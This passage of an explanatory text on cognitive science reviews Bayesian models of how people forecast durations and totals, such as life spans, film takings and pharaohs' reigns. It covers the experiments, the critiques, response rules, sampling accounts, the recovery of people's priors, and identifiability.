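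The results are also evidence against a Bayesian model with one all-purpose prior. Gott's rule, which always doubles the elapsed time, predicts that a man of 18 will live to 36 and a man of 96 to 192. Griffiths and Tenenbaum plotted these forecasts next to the students' answers, and the two did not match. Caves argues on mathematical grounds that Gott's predictions apply exactly when the prior behind them does. The experiment suggests that people do not use that prior for every topic, and that they have some idea of how different quantities vary.

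That conclusion concerns the group, since later critics objected that only medians had been tested and not any individual's reasoning.

### Pharaohs, cakes, waiting times and marriages

The answers about pharaohs had the right pattern for an Erlang prior but were slightly too high. A wrong parameter would produce this error, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned. The median answer was 30 years. An Erlang distribution with a median of 30 has a β of 17.9, nearly twice the true value. With this prior the model adds 12.4 years to the time already reigned instead of 6.5, so the forecast for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years rises from 17.5 to 23.4. The new forecasts came close to the first group's answers.

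The check is persuasive because the new β came from different students answering a different question. A close match would have meant much less if the researchers had chosen β to fit the original forecasts. The researchers suggest that the students reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs and shortened the reigns for ancient conditions, but not by enough. Answers also varied more between students on this topic than on the others, as one would expect if few of them knew much about pharaohs.

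The wording of the question may also explain part of the error. In it, a student opens a history book and notices that in 4000 BC a pharaoh had been ruling for 11 years. If that date is effectively random, the list of 126 pharaohs has the same problem as the railway timetable because it counts each reign once, so the likelihood should be the same for every total above 11 years. The forecast would then be about 21 years instead of 17.5, even with the true β.

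The elapsed times could help to separate the two explanations. A β of 17.9 with the random-encounter likelihood adds 12.4 years to the elapsed time, however long the pharaoh has ruled. The true β with the flat likelihood adds nearly 15 years after one year of rule but less than 9 after 23 years. But these differences are small compared with the spread of opinion about pharaohs, and the follow-up survey is direct evidence that students overestimate the length of reigns.

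The question about cakes tested whether people can forecast well when the times follow no simple pattern. Baking times fit none of the three families, and those in real recipes are distributed irregularly, as in the invented recipe book. The students' forecasts were still close to the model's. This suggests that they knew more about baking times than the average and the general shape of the distribution, although it does not show that they remembered hundreds of recipes.

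In traditional queueing theory, the probability of a very long time on hold falls exponentially, as in an Erlang distribution, but some newer studies have found power laws. Under an Erlang prior the expected remaining wait never changes, whereas under a power law it grows with the time already spent waiting. A power law with a γ of 2.43 fitted the median answers with smaller squared errors than the best-fitting Gaussian or Erlang prior. It predicts a total wait of about 4 minutes after 3 minutes on hold, and about 31 after 23. This prior was fitted to the answers themselves, so the close fit is not evidence that the forecasts were optimal.

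The researchers dropped the question of how long a marriage would last because 52% of the students answered "forever". This made the median "forever" too, which cannot be plotted on a curve in years. The answers were sensible, since the real share of marriages that do not end in divorce is close to 52%. A prior for when a marriage will end in divorce must give some probability to the possibility that it never will, and the same holds for any event that may not happen.

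### How close the match was

Griffiths and Tenenbaum used a graph to show that the forecasts matched the model, and did not report a statistical test. Marcus and Davis object that the graph made the match look better than it was, because it showed total lengths. A poem whose 32nd line has just been read must have at least 32 lines, so only the number of lines still to come is a real prediction. Marcus and Davis's supplement gives these remaining lengths for poems, using data that Griffiths supplied.

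| Line read out | 2 | 5 | 12 | 32 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines remaining, students | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Lines remaining, model | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 19 |

At line 12, the students predicted 8 more lines, twice the model's 4. The corresponding totals, 20 and 16, look much closer on a graph that runs up to about 100. The students' answers still rise where the model's do at the far end, so the model has some predictive value, but "indistinguishable" is too strong for this topic.

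The table also gives reason to doubt that the students' predictions follow the curve implied by a power law. Under a pure power law, the number of lines remaining should grow in proportion to the line number, which ranges from 2 to 67. The students instead added between 8 and 10 lines at the first four values, close to the constant addition of an Erlang prior, and only the answer for line 67 breaks the pattern. The model's predictions aren't proportional either, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated them from the actual records, which follow a power law only approximately. The poem results therefore support the claim that people know something about how long poems are, but provide little evidence about whether people expect a power law.

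Marcus and Davis also question whether the model's forecasts are optimal. They found that the favourite passages in a collection from the Academy of American Poets cluster at the beginnings and ends of poems, with last lines chosen about twice as often as first lines. A model built on that collection predicts only two more lines after line 12, 32 or 67, far fewer than the students predicted. The comparison is inexact because the typical passage in the collection is four lines long, while the question concerned a single line.

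Their objection about films is similar. The model assumes that someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any level of takings up to its final total, but big films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in the first three days, so hardly anyone can have heard that it had made $10 million. If people hear about a film at a random moment in its run, it will usually have earned most of its final total. The best forecast would then be well below one and a half times the current figure, and the students whose forecasts matched the 2006 model would have guessed too high.

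## Turning a posterior into a stated forecast

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2006 model predicts that a film that has earned $40 million so far will earn about $60 million in total. That figure depends on the response rule as well as the prior and the likelihood. The posterior gives some probability to every total above $40 million, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose its median. The most probable total under the same posterior is $40 million, and the mean is about $96 million.

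All three figures come from one formula. For a power-law prior and a single random encounter, the posterior density is γ × t^γ / t_total^(γ+1) for any t_total ≥ t.

- The height falls as the total grows, so the most probable total, or mode, is t itself.
- The median is t × 2^(1/γ), as derived earlier. With a γ of 1.71, that is about $60 million.
- The mean is γt/(γ − 1), which is 1.71 × 40 / 0.71, or about $96 million.

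### What each response rule is good for

In decision theory, the choice between these answers depends on a loss function, which sets a penalty for every combination of forecast and true total. The best forecast has the lowest average penalty under the posterior. Ohio State University's *Loss functions* (2017) gives the best forecast for three symmetric losses: the mode for all-or-nothing loss, the median for linear loss and the mean for quadratic loss.

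All-or-nothing loss penalises every miss equally, however large. Nobody can predict a film's takings to the dollar, so suppose there is a prize for coming within $5 million. The best forecast is then $45 million, because the posterior is highest between $40 million and $50 million. That forecast wins 32% of the time. As the permitted margin shrinks, the best forecast moves down towards $40 million.

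Linear loss penalises a miss of $20 million twice as heavily as a miss of $10 million. Raising the forecast by $1 million reduces the loss if the true total is higher and increases it by the same amount if the total is lower. The forecaster should therefore keep raising the forecast until the total is equally likely to be above or below it, which happens at the median.

Under quadratic loss, a miss of $20 million costs four times as much as a miss of $10 million. The average penalty equals the variance of the posterior plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, so the mean is best. Large misses dominate, which gives rare blockbusters a strong pull. A film at $40 million has only a 2% chance of passing $400 million, yet that chance contributes about $19 million of the $96 million. (With a γ of 2 or less the variance is infinite, and so is the average penalty for any forecast.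 The difference between two forecasts is still finite if γ is above 1, and it still favours the mean.)

The choice of rule matters most when the posterior is lopsided. The table applies the three rules to the film, to a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years (using the true β of 9.34) and to an 18-year-old man.

| Response rule | Loss it minimises | Film at $40 million | Pharaoh, 11 years | Man of 18 |
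|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | All-or-nothing | $40 million | 11 years | 71 years |
| Median | Linear | $60 million | 17.5 years | 71 years |
| Mean | Quadratic | $96 million | 20.3 years | 71 years |

All three losses treat high and low errors alike, which does not suit someone who has to meet a train. Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* derives a rule for when one kind of error is worse. The chance that the true total exceeds the forecast should equal the loss for each unit too high, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss for each unit too low. If overestimating by a minute is three times as bad as underestimating by a minute, the trip should have at least a 75% chance of lasting as long as the forecast. In the example from the first section, where the friend calls after 20 minutes, the person meeting the train should forecast 30 minutes, although the median is 50.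 For the film, the same three-to-one ratio gives a forecast of about $47 million, and the reverse ratio gives about $90 million.

The students in 2006 read nothing about how their errors would be scored, so the researchers assumed that they reported the median. The students' answers about films support this assumption if their prior matched the records, because the mode and the mean would both have been far from those answers. But a student who thought blockbusters were rarer than they are (a γ of 3) and reported the mean would also have multiplied the current figure by 1.5.

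### Answering with a random draw

A forecaster may also name one total at random instead of summarising the posterior, with each total's chance of being chosen equal to its posterior probability. Under this response rule, half the answers about the film would lie between $47 million and $90 million, and one in ten would be above $154 million. The median answer of a large group would still be about $60 million, so the medians from 2006 don't show whether people followed this rule or reported the posterior median.

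The spread of the answers is more informative. If everyone had the same posterior and reported its median, everyone would give the same answer. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) compared each quantile of the 2006 answers, such as the lower quartile, with the same quantile of the posterior. Across seven topics combined, the two agreed closely, although the answers about life spans were less spread out than the posterior. Random draws from the posterior would produce this agreement, but so could students who each reported a median and had different priors. The data cannot rule that out, because each student gave only one answer on each topic.

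A random draw is a worse forecast than the median. For the film, the median misses the true total by about $48 million on average, and a single draw by about $80 million. Averaging several draws reduces the extra error. With a bell-shaped posterior, the typical error is 41% larger than the best forecast's for one draw, 15% larger for the average of three, and 5% larger for the average of ten.

Vul and colleagues argue that stopping after one or a few draws from the posterior can be a sensible use of effort. They begin with choices between two options, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. They assume that the probability that the better-supported option is right is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Someone who used the full posterior would then choose correctly 75% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, one draw gives 67%, and following the majority of three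 draws gives 70%, so the first draw provides two-thirds of the possible gain over guessing.

Further draws take time that could go towards other decisions. Suppose that carrying out each choice takes one second, each draw takes a tenth of a second, and the only penalty for a wrong choice is the time spent on it. In 100 seconds, someone who guesses makes 100 choices and gets 50 right. With one draw per choice, the person makes about 91 choices and gets about 61 right; with three draws, the person makes about 77 and gets about 54 right. With twenty draws, there is time for only 33 choices, of which at most 25 would be right.

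The same reasoning applies to forecasts of a quantity if the reward shrinks as the error grows. Extra draws help little when the posterior is much wider than the error the reward tolerates, because even the best forecast will usually miss, or when it is much narrower, because any draw will be close enough. Vul and colleagues compare these cases to dropping a ball of paper into a bin from the top of the Empire State Building and from an inch above the bin. Careful aim helps only from heights in between. For posteriors of intermediate width, the best number of draws can reach 70 if each draw takes little enough time.

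If people allocate their effort in this way, they should take more draws when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly chose between two options with different chances of paying off. They inferred the number of draws from how often people chose the better option. The inferred number was higher in studies with more money at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. The studies differed in many other ways and did not involve forecasts of duration, so this is only indirect support for random draws in the 2006 answers.

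The argument assumes that each draw comes from the correct posterior and is independent of the others, but a mind might need a good deal of work to produce even one such draw. Vul and colleagues call their estimate of the time required speculation. They also point out that a few draws will usually miss a rare disaster. Someone who imagines a single outcome of Russian roulette will overlook the bullet five times out of six, and someone who draws one total for the film will overlook the chance of a $400 million blockbuster 98% of the time. That does little harm if the penalty for an error grows in proportion to its size, but much more if it grows with the square of its size.

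### Could two memories be enough?

Random draws still require each person to have a posterior to draw from, and so a fairly full idea of how totals vary. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, questioned whether the 2006 results showed that individuals had this knowledge. They recalled a contest in which visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was within a pound of the truth, although few visitors can have known much about the weight of oxen. Students' combined answers might likewise match the Bayesian forecast even if no single student could produce it.

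They built a model of a forecaster who remembers only a few cases, with the following steps.

1. Recall k instances of the kind of event in question, each a random draw from the real distribution of totals.
2. Discard any instance smaller than t, since it cannot match the present case.
3. Report the smallest of those that remain.
4. If none remain, add a fixed proportion g to the elapsed value, giving (1 + g) × t.

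Mozer and colleagues found that two remembered instances were enough, with g set to 0.3. Suppose people are asked how long a man of 50 will live. Someone who recalls people who died at 70 and 89 answers 70. Someone who recalls deaths at 14 and 36 has to guess, because both are below 50, and answers 65, which is 30% above the man's age. Neither person uses a full distribution of lifespans.

Reporting the smallest remembered instance lowers the forecast, much as the random-encounter likelihood does by favouring smaller totals. If somebody recalls two films that both passed $40 million, the lower of their totals has a median of about $65 million under the fitted power law, close to the Bayesian forecast of $60 million. With ten such films, the median of the lowest total falls to about $44 million, so in this model remembering more films eventually makes the forecast worse.

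To test the model, Mozer and colleagues simulated as many people as had answered each question in 2006, took the median of the simulated forecasts, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The table gives each model's error in predicting the students' medians. An error of 0 is a perfect fit, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting the students' average for every elapsed value.

| Topic | Bayesian model | Two-instance model |
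|---|---|---|
| Baking time of a cake | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Time in the House | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Film takings | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Film running time | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Length of a poem | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Time on hold | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Pharaoh's reign | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Life span | 0.26 | 1.25 |

The two-instance model fitted better on six of the eight topics, but only its advantage on cakes was large. On film running times, neither model beat a constant forecast. This is partly because a bell curve predicts similar totals for most elapsed times, so the students' medians varied little and small errors counted heavily. The medians varied no more between simulated experiments than the researchers estimated for the real one, so using two instances per person does not seem to have scattered the simulated answers too widely.

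The model's life-span forecasts failed at only one age, 96. Few people live past that age, so under the bell curve from 2006 about four in five pairs of remembered life spans include none above 96. Most simulated people therefore had to guess by adding 30% to 96, which gives 124.8 years. When Mozer and colleagues cut g, the fraction added, to 0.03 for this topic, the forecast fell to about 99 years and the error fell to 0.19, below the Bayesian model's 0.26.

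They justified the cut by saying that people know roughly how long humans can live. That is reasonable, but it gives the forecaster some of the knowledge that the model was meant to do without. A person who adds 30% to the time a cake has been in the oven and 3% to the age of an old man already knows something about how the two quantities vary. The parameter also gave the two-instance model flexibility that the Bayesian model lacked on topics where its prior came straight from records.

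Still, the fits show that we can't tell from the 2006 medians alone how much any one student knew. The two accounts differ in how they describe individuals, so a better test has to ask each person several questions.

### Why a chain of questions can separate the models

The two-instance model is hard to test even when people are asked repeatedly, because it predicts different answers for people with different memories. A researcher who doesn't know which two films someone remembers has to estimate them from the answers, and could then fit the model to almost anyone's answers. *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) avoided this problem with iterated learning, in which each answer determines the next question.

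Suppose the first question is about a man of 39 and the participant predicts a life span of 80. The computer picks an age at random between 0 and 80, say 23, and asks about a man of that age. If the answer is 74, the computer picks the next age between 0 and 74, and so on.

Under the Bayesian model, the distribution of answers converges to the participant's own prior, whatever the first question was. In each round, the computer draws an elapsed value for the current total from the random-encounter likelihood, and the participant then draws a new total from the posterior given that value. Because the second step reverses the first, totals that followed the prior before the round still follow it afterwards. If they did not follow the prior, each round brings their distribution closer to it, as long as the chain can get from any total to any other.

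In the train example, trips of 30, 50 and 100 minutes have prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The table gives the probability that the participant names the 100-minute train, for one chain that starts from an answer of 30 minutes and another that starts from 100.

| Further questions | Start from 30 minutes | Start from 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
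| 4 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Both chains approach the prior probability of 0.3, and by the fourth question the starting point hardly matters.

A passenger with two fixed memories, one trip of 50 minutes and one of 100, behaves differently. Once the computer picks a time of 50 minutes or less, the passenger answers 50. Every later time must then also be 50 minutes or less, so the answer stays at 50. More generally, the chain falls to the person's smallest remembered instance and stays there. The guessing parameter g doesn't affect where the chain ends, so changing it can't fix the model.

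The Bayesian prediction depends on the response rule too, so the method tests a prior and a response rule together. In this example, a passenger who had the full prior but always reported the median would also end up repeating 50, since 50 is the median for every elapsed time up to 50 minutes. The answers are guaranteed to converge to the prior distribution only if each is a random draw from the posterior.

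### What 35 people answered

Lewandowsky and colleagues tested 35 people at universities in Western Australia and Louisiana. Each person answered eight chains of 20 questions, on the topics from 2006 except time in the House, which Australians were unlikely to know about. The computer mixed the chains, so a question about a poem might follow one about a cake. Each chain began with one of the five values from the earlier experiment.

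The effect of the starting value faded quickly. Within one to four questions, depending on the topic, people who had started from different values no longer gave significantly different answers. With only about seven people for each starting value, the test could easily have missed moderate differences, so exactly how fast the effect faded is uncertain.

The researchers then compared the last ten answers in each chain with what the two models predicted. They left out time on hold, which had no agreed record, and marriages, which differ between the two countries. The table gives the typical gap between the predicted and observed distributions, in each topic's units.

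| Topic | Bayesian model | Two-instance model |
|---|---|---|
| Film takings ($ million) | 34.59 | 125.15 |
| Length of a poem (lines) | 3.56 | 2.86 |
| Life span (years) | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Pharaoh's reign (years) | 3.33 | 16.85 |
| Film running time (minutes) | 10.74 | 18.55 |
| Baking time of a cake (minutes) | 6.97 | 10.92 |
| Average | 11.10 | 30.13 |

The Bayesian model came closer on four topics and on average, while the two-instance model did slightly better on poems and life spans. The averages exaggerate the difference because they mix dollars, lines and years, and film takings have by far the largest numbers. Without films, the averages are 6.4 for the Bayesian model and 11.1 for the two-instance model. Giving the rival model five or ten instances instead of two made its fit worse on every topic.

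Individuals' answers are stronger evidence against the two-instance model. Once a chain has settled, that model predicts the same total for every elapsed value, so a line fitted to a person's last ten answers should be flat. The average slope was above zero on all six topics. For film takings it was 0.86, and only one person in 35 had a slope of zero or less. For running times, 16 people had a slope of zero or less, but the Bayesian model also predicts a nearly flat line for that topic when elapsed times are short.

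These slopes do not fit the Bayesian model perfectly either. A power law with a γ of 1.71 implies that the median forecast for a film starts from zero and rises by $1.50 for each extra dollar taken. The average line started from about $44 million and rose by only 86 cents. The pharaoh forecasts were closer, with a slope of 0.82 where an Erlang prior implies 1. People clearly adjusted their forecasts to the elapsed value, but the film answers are little evidence that each person followed a power-law curve.

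Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people behave as if they had the right prior and drew from the posterior. They add that nobody can observe the prior and the response rule separately, so a different pair might produce the same answers. Their result also counts against other models with a small, fixed set of memories, because someone who averaged the remembered instances above t, or picked one at random, would keep giving the same few totals.

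The results are compatible with a model in which people recall only a few instances at a time, if the instances change from question to question. Suppose that a cook has seen many cakes, and on each question recalls a handful, filters and weights them as in the recipe-book example, and picks one at random in proportion to its weight. The choice is approximately a draw from the posterior, so this experiment could not distinguish the cook from one who did the full Bayesian calculation. The chains do make it unlikely that a person's whole knowledge of a topic consists of two cases.

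### Collecting several answers from each person

A researcher who wants to know how individuals forecast therefore needs several answers from each person, at different elapsed values. Ten answers about films from each of ten people can show whether any one person's forecasts rise smoothly, stay flat or jump between a few remembered totals, which one answer from each of a hundred people cannot.

Asking for the same forecast more than once helps identify the response rule. A person's answers should vary if they are random draws from the posterior, but not if they are its median. Memory complicates this test because people may reuse their earlier draws. When Vul and colleagues asked people several times to guess the price of products such as diamond rings, each person's guesses varied much less than real prices did, while the differences between people were closer to the real spread. Reused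 draws could explain this result, but each person may instead have had a narrow and mistaken idea of prices.

Vul and colleagues favour reuse, because earlier experiments had found that a person's two guesses are less alike after a longer delay or when the person has poorer working memory. It therefore makes sense to leave time between repeated questions and fill it with other topics. The researcher can also tell participants how errors will count, for example by paying for forecasts within 10% of the truth, which removes the need to guess which response rule is best.

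Chains of questions work only with invented cases, because the researcher has to choose the next elapsed value, and in a real event the date determines it. Orr could not ask the Metaculus forecasters what they would have predicted if the Omicron wave had been half as old. Many of them gave too few answers for Orr to tell whether they reported a mean, a median or a random draw, so the choice of the mean remains an assumption.

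## Fitting the model and recovering people's priors

Records can supply a prior for cake baking times and life spans, but people also make forecasts about things that have no records. Suppose the year is 2075, medicine has advanced greatly, and you meet a man of 60. Most people can guess how long he will live, although nobody has a table of life spans for 2075. Tauber and Steyvers (2013), in *Inferring Subjective Prior Knowledge*, asked students this question and worked backwards from their answers to the prior that would explain them.

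Griffiths and Tenenbaum had already used a simpler method to infer people's prior for time on hold from their answers. They found the curve with the smallest squared errors from the median answers. That method gives one best value without showing how many others fit nearly as well, and it ignores the spread of individual answers around each median. Tauber and Steyvers used Bayes' rule for the fitting too, which deals with both problems.

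### Two layers of inference

The forecaster knows the elapsed time and has a prior, and wants to know the total. The researcher knows the elapsed time and the forecaster's answer, and wants to know the prior. Each can use Bayes' rule. For the researcher it reads:

P(prior | answers) ∝ P(answers | prior) × P(prior)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(prior) is the researcher's belief, before seeing any answers, about which priors people are likely to have. To find P(answers | prior), the researcher takes a candidate prior, uses it to solve the forecaster's problem, and works out how probable the actual answers would be.

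Suppose a student forecasts a total reign of 20 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 3, 25 years for one who has ruled for 11, and 40 years for one who has ruled for 23. The researcher treats three candidate priors as equally likely at the outset and assumes that each answer is a random draw from the student's posterior under the random-encounter likelihood. For a pharaoh who has ruled for t years, the probability density of an answer y is (1/β) × e^(−(y − t)/β) under an Erlang prior and γ × t^γ / y^(γ+1) under a power law.

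| Candidate prior | 20 after 3 | 25 after 11 | 40 after 23 | Researcher's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang, β = 10 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Erlang, β = 18 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.56 |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

The last column is the product of the three densities in each row, divided by the sum of the three products. Most of the evidence against the power law comes from the first answer, because a forecaster with that prior would rarely expect a reign of 3 years to reach 20. The answers favour the larger β only slightly, so the researcher should not yet claim to know β.

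### From candidate priors to simulated answers

A real analysis considers a continuous range of parameters instead of three fixed candidates. Tauber and Steyvers proceeded as follows.

1. Choose the families. They allowed a Gaussian, an Erlang and a Pareto distribution, which is a power law with a γ above 1, and gave each a starting probability of one third.
2. Choose a range for each family's parameters, wide enough not to settle the answer in advance.
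3. State how a posterior becomes an answer. They treated every answer as one random draw.
4. Sample from the researcher's posterior, to find which families and parameters make the answers probable.
5. Use the sampled priors to simulate new answers, and compare these with the real ones.

The fourth step needs a computer because there are too many possible priors to list. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from some setting, such as an Erlang prior with a β of 10, and proposes a change, perhaps to a β of 11 or to a different family. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change to a more probable setting and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one. After many steps, the share of steps spent at each setting approximates that setting's posterior probability. If 90% of the steps were at Erlang priors, the researcher gives that family a probability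 of 0.9.

The program has to solve the forecaster's problem again for every setting it tries. This is quick for the Erlang and power-law formulas but slow for models whose best answer has no formula. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, trained a neural network to approximate the best answer for any setting. Training took ten minutes, and the program could then draw 20,000 samples for a typical set of 60 responses in about ten seconds. They ran four chains for each analysis, discarded the early steps, and checked that the chains agreed.

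The third step has to allow for variation in people's answers. If people report the exact median of their posterior, the model allows only one answer for each prior and elapsed time, so a student who rounds 23.4 to 25 has given an answer with zero probability under the model. A model in which people report a random draw from their posterior already includes variation, but one in which they report the median needs an added error term, whose size the researcher also has to estimate.

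The two choices can produce quite different priors. Suppose every student adds exactly 12 years to the time a pharaoh has already reigned. A researcher who assumes that students report medians, with a little error, will recover a β of 17.3, because the median of an Erlang posterior lies 0.693β above the elapsed time. If the researcher assumes random draws instead, the best-fitting β is the average number of years added, which is 12. The implied mean reign falls from about 35 years to 24, although the answers are the same. Students all adding the same number would be evidence against random draws, but real answers vary for many reasons. Tauber and Steyvers chose random draws as a technical simplification and did not explore the effect of that choice.

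### What 25 students' answers implied

Tauber and Steyvers tested 25 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, in an online survey. Seven of the eight topics came from the 2006 experiment, and the eighth was the life span of a man met in 2075. Each student answered 40 questions in random order, covering every topic at all five elapsed values. In 2006, each participant had seen only one value per topic.

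If any of a student's five answers on a topic was below the elapsed value, the researchers dropped all five. This left 20 to 25 students for each topic with a reported count. They then pooled the students' answers, so each recovered prior was based on about a hundred or more answers.

On every topic, one family had all of the posterior probability. For the six topics with records, the recovered priors had much the same form as the records, even though the program did not use them. This match supports the 2006 conclusion that people know roughly how these quantities vary. Recovering the priors without the records also relaxes an assumption of the earlier work, which had used the records in the model as a stand-in for people's beliefs.

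Compared with the records, the recovered priors for life spans, film running times and pharaohs' reigns were slightly too high, and some students overestimated film takings and terms in the House. A model fitted in this way is descriptive, meaning that it represents what people seem to believe, whether or not they are right.

The recovered prior for life spans also lacked the infant deaths found in real records. Students may know that some babies die, but no question concerned anyone under 18, so the recovered curve below that age comes entirely from the shape of the chosen family of distributions. To learn what people believe about short totals, researchers have to ask about short elapsed times.

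For 2075, the recovered prior resembled the one for present-day life spans but had a mean of about 105 years. There are no records to check that figure against, and the students had presumably never thought about the question before. Their answers were still consistent with an orderly set of expectations, perhaps because they started from present life spans and adjusted upwards. The method's ability to recover a prior without such records is an advantage, although a good fit here is not evidence about whether people will live to 105.

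### Why waiting times changed family

For time on hold, the new analysis favoured an Erlang prior, whereas the 2006 analysis had favoured a power law. Tauber and Steyvers did not know whether the change came from the method or the students. Both explanations are plausible, because the two fitting methods respond to different features of the answers.

Suppose one student who has been on hold for 1 minute predicts a total of 10 minutes. Under the power law from 2006, a random draw has a density of about 0.0009 at that answer. Under an Erlang prior with a β of 5 minutes, the density is 0.033, about 37 times as high. A few such answers could make the pooled analysis favour another prior over a power law without changing the median prediction for a 1-minute wait, so they would not affect the fit to medians. That fit gives most weight to errors of several minutes, which are more likely at long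 elapsed times.

The recovered family also depends on the likelihood. An Erlang prior with the random-encounter likelihood gives exactly the same forecasts as an exponential prior with the still-going likelihood, since dividing the Erlang curve by t_total leaves an exponential one. The two priors differ on short waits, which are rare under the Erlang and the most common under the exponential. Callers are present from the start of the wait, so the exponential may better describe what they believe. Even a posterior probability of 1 for the Erlang means only that it fitted better than the other two families under one likelihood and one response rule.

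### Pooled answers and individual people

Certainty about a family can also come from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose that, on average, one family makes each answer 10% more probable than its rival does. Over 115 independent answers, the advantage compounds to more than 50,000 to 1. But if the 115 answers come from 23 people, and each person's five answers reflect a single opinion about the topic, the evidence may be closer to 23 independent answers. The advantage is then about 9 to 1, and the rival family still has a reasonable chance.

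A pooled prior may also fail to match any individual's beliefs. If half of the students add 5 years to a pharaoh's reign and the other half add 25, the pooled random-draw model recovers a β of 15. It would then often simulate answers near 15 added years, which no student gave. A graph of the pooled answers would show this gap, but if opinions varied more smoothly, the pooled model could fit well while still misrepresenting disagreement between people as uncertainty within each person.

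The alternative is to give each person a separate prior. Tauber and Steyvers point out that their method allows this, and that people probably differ on topics where their beliefs do not match the records. But one person usually gives too few answers for a precise estimate. If someone's five random draws add 18 years on average, the 95% confidence interval for that person's β runs from about 9 to 55. With 120 independent draws, it would run from about 15 to 22.

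A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling everyone and fitting each person separately. It gives each person their own β but assumes that these values come from a common distribution, which the program estimates at the same time. This pulls the estimate for someone who has given five scattered answers towards the group average, but barely changes the estimate for someone who has given fifty consistent ones. The model is useful for forecasting tournaments, where some people make dozens of predictions and many make one or two, although the researcher still learns little about any particular person who made only one.

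### Why one forecast cannot identify a prior

Suppose somebody predicts that a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years will reign for 23 in total, and that this prediction is the median of their posterior distribution. An Erlang prior fits if 0.693β equals the 12 added years, which gives a β of about 17.3. A power law fits if 2^(1/γ) equals 23/11, which gives a γ of about 0.94. A bell curve with a mean of 24.7 years and a standard deviation of 7 also fits, as do others, because a change in the mean can offset a change in the standard deviation.

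| Prior | Forecast after 3 years | After 11 years | After 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 24.7, standard deviation 7 | 22 | 23 | 28 |
| Erlang, β = 17.3 | 15 | 23 | 35 |
| Power law, γ = 0.94 | 6 | 23 | 48 |

If everybody answered 23 when asked about year 11, even a thousand responses would not separate these three priors, but adding a question about year 3 or year 23 would help a lot. The researcher can work out the most useful elapsed values before recruiting anybody.

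The choice of candidate priors can accidentally determine which prior a person appears to hold. A power law with a γ of 0.94 does not have a finite sum, so it is not a proper probability distribution, although the posterior it produces is. A program that allows only Pareto distributions as power-law priors would exclude it whatever answers people gave. With a γ above 1, the median forecast is less than double the elapsed time, as long as that time is above the distribution's minimum. A student who more than doubles the elapsed time may then appear to have an Erlang prior only because the program excluded the power law that fitted.

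### When different explanations fit equally well

Asking for forecasts at several elapsed values helps to identify the prior if the likelihood and response rule are known. If they are not, different combinations of prior, likelihood and response rule can still give the same answers at every elapsed value, and so fit the data equally well. When this happens, the model is not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its parameters.

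*How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) gives a broad definition, by which a Bayesian model is identified if its posterior probabilities have a finite sum. This condition is enough for the calculation to work, but it doesn't guarantee that people's answers determine the result. For the waiting times, a γ of 2.43 with the random-encounter likelihood gives the same forecasts as a γ of 3.43 with the still-going likelihood, so the answers cannot change the relative plausibility of the two pairs. A researcher who starts out thinking the first pair twice as plausible as the second will still get a probability of two thirds for it after a million answers.

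*Cognitive effort and active inference* similarly argues that, in demanding tasks, different combinations of prior beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, and that the researcher's assumptions force a unique solution that is not always correct. A simple test is to repeat the analysis with different starting beliefs. If the recovered prior changes with them, people's answers contain little information about that prior.

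Straub and colleagues studied how a prior can be confused with a loss function in tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. Someone who keeps throwing short may expect targets to be near, or may mind overshooting more than undershooting. The researchers generated 100 sets of responses from simulated people with known priors and losses. Their program recovered the prior more accurately when they gave it the true loss than when it had to estimate both.

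They then simulated throwers who saw the target clearly on some trials and poorly on others. The prior has more influence on where a thrower believes the target is when the target is hard to see, whereas the loss function does not affect that belief. In the simulation, 45 trials at each of two levels of clarity separated the prior from the cost of effort better than 90 trials at either level alone.

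### What the 2026 theory adds

In *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) proved more general results of this kind for people who estimate a single quantity, such as the angle of a line, from a noisy impression of it. The loss is the size of the error raised to some power, so the best estimate is the posterior median when the exponent is 1 and the posterior mean when it is 2. With enough trials and little noise, researchers who know the exponent can recover both the prior and how finely people perceive each value.

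If the loss function's exponent is unknown and the noise never changes, an error in the prior can offset an error in the exponent, so a model can fit well even when its prior is wrong. Hahn and colleagues found this with simulated data on line orientation. When they fitted the data with the wrong exponent, the recovered prior put too much or too little probability on vertical and horizontal lines, yet the model fitted as well as it did with the right exponent.

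In principle, two noise levels are enough to separate the prior from the loss in almost all of these models. Hahn and colleagues checked this against an experiment in which people reproduced the angle of striped patterns shown for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials at one duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5. Splitting the same number of trials between two very different durations could widen the gap to more than 20. In simulations, going from one noise level to four often helped more than doubling the number of trials.

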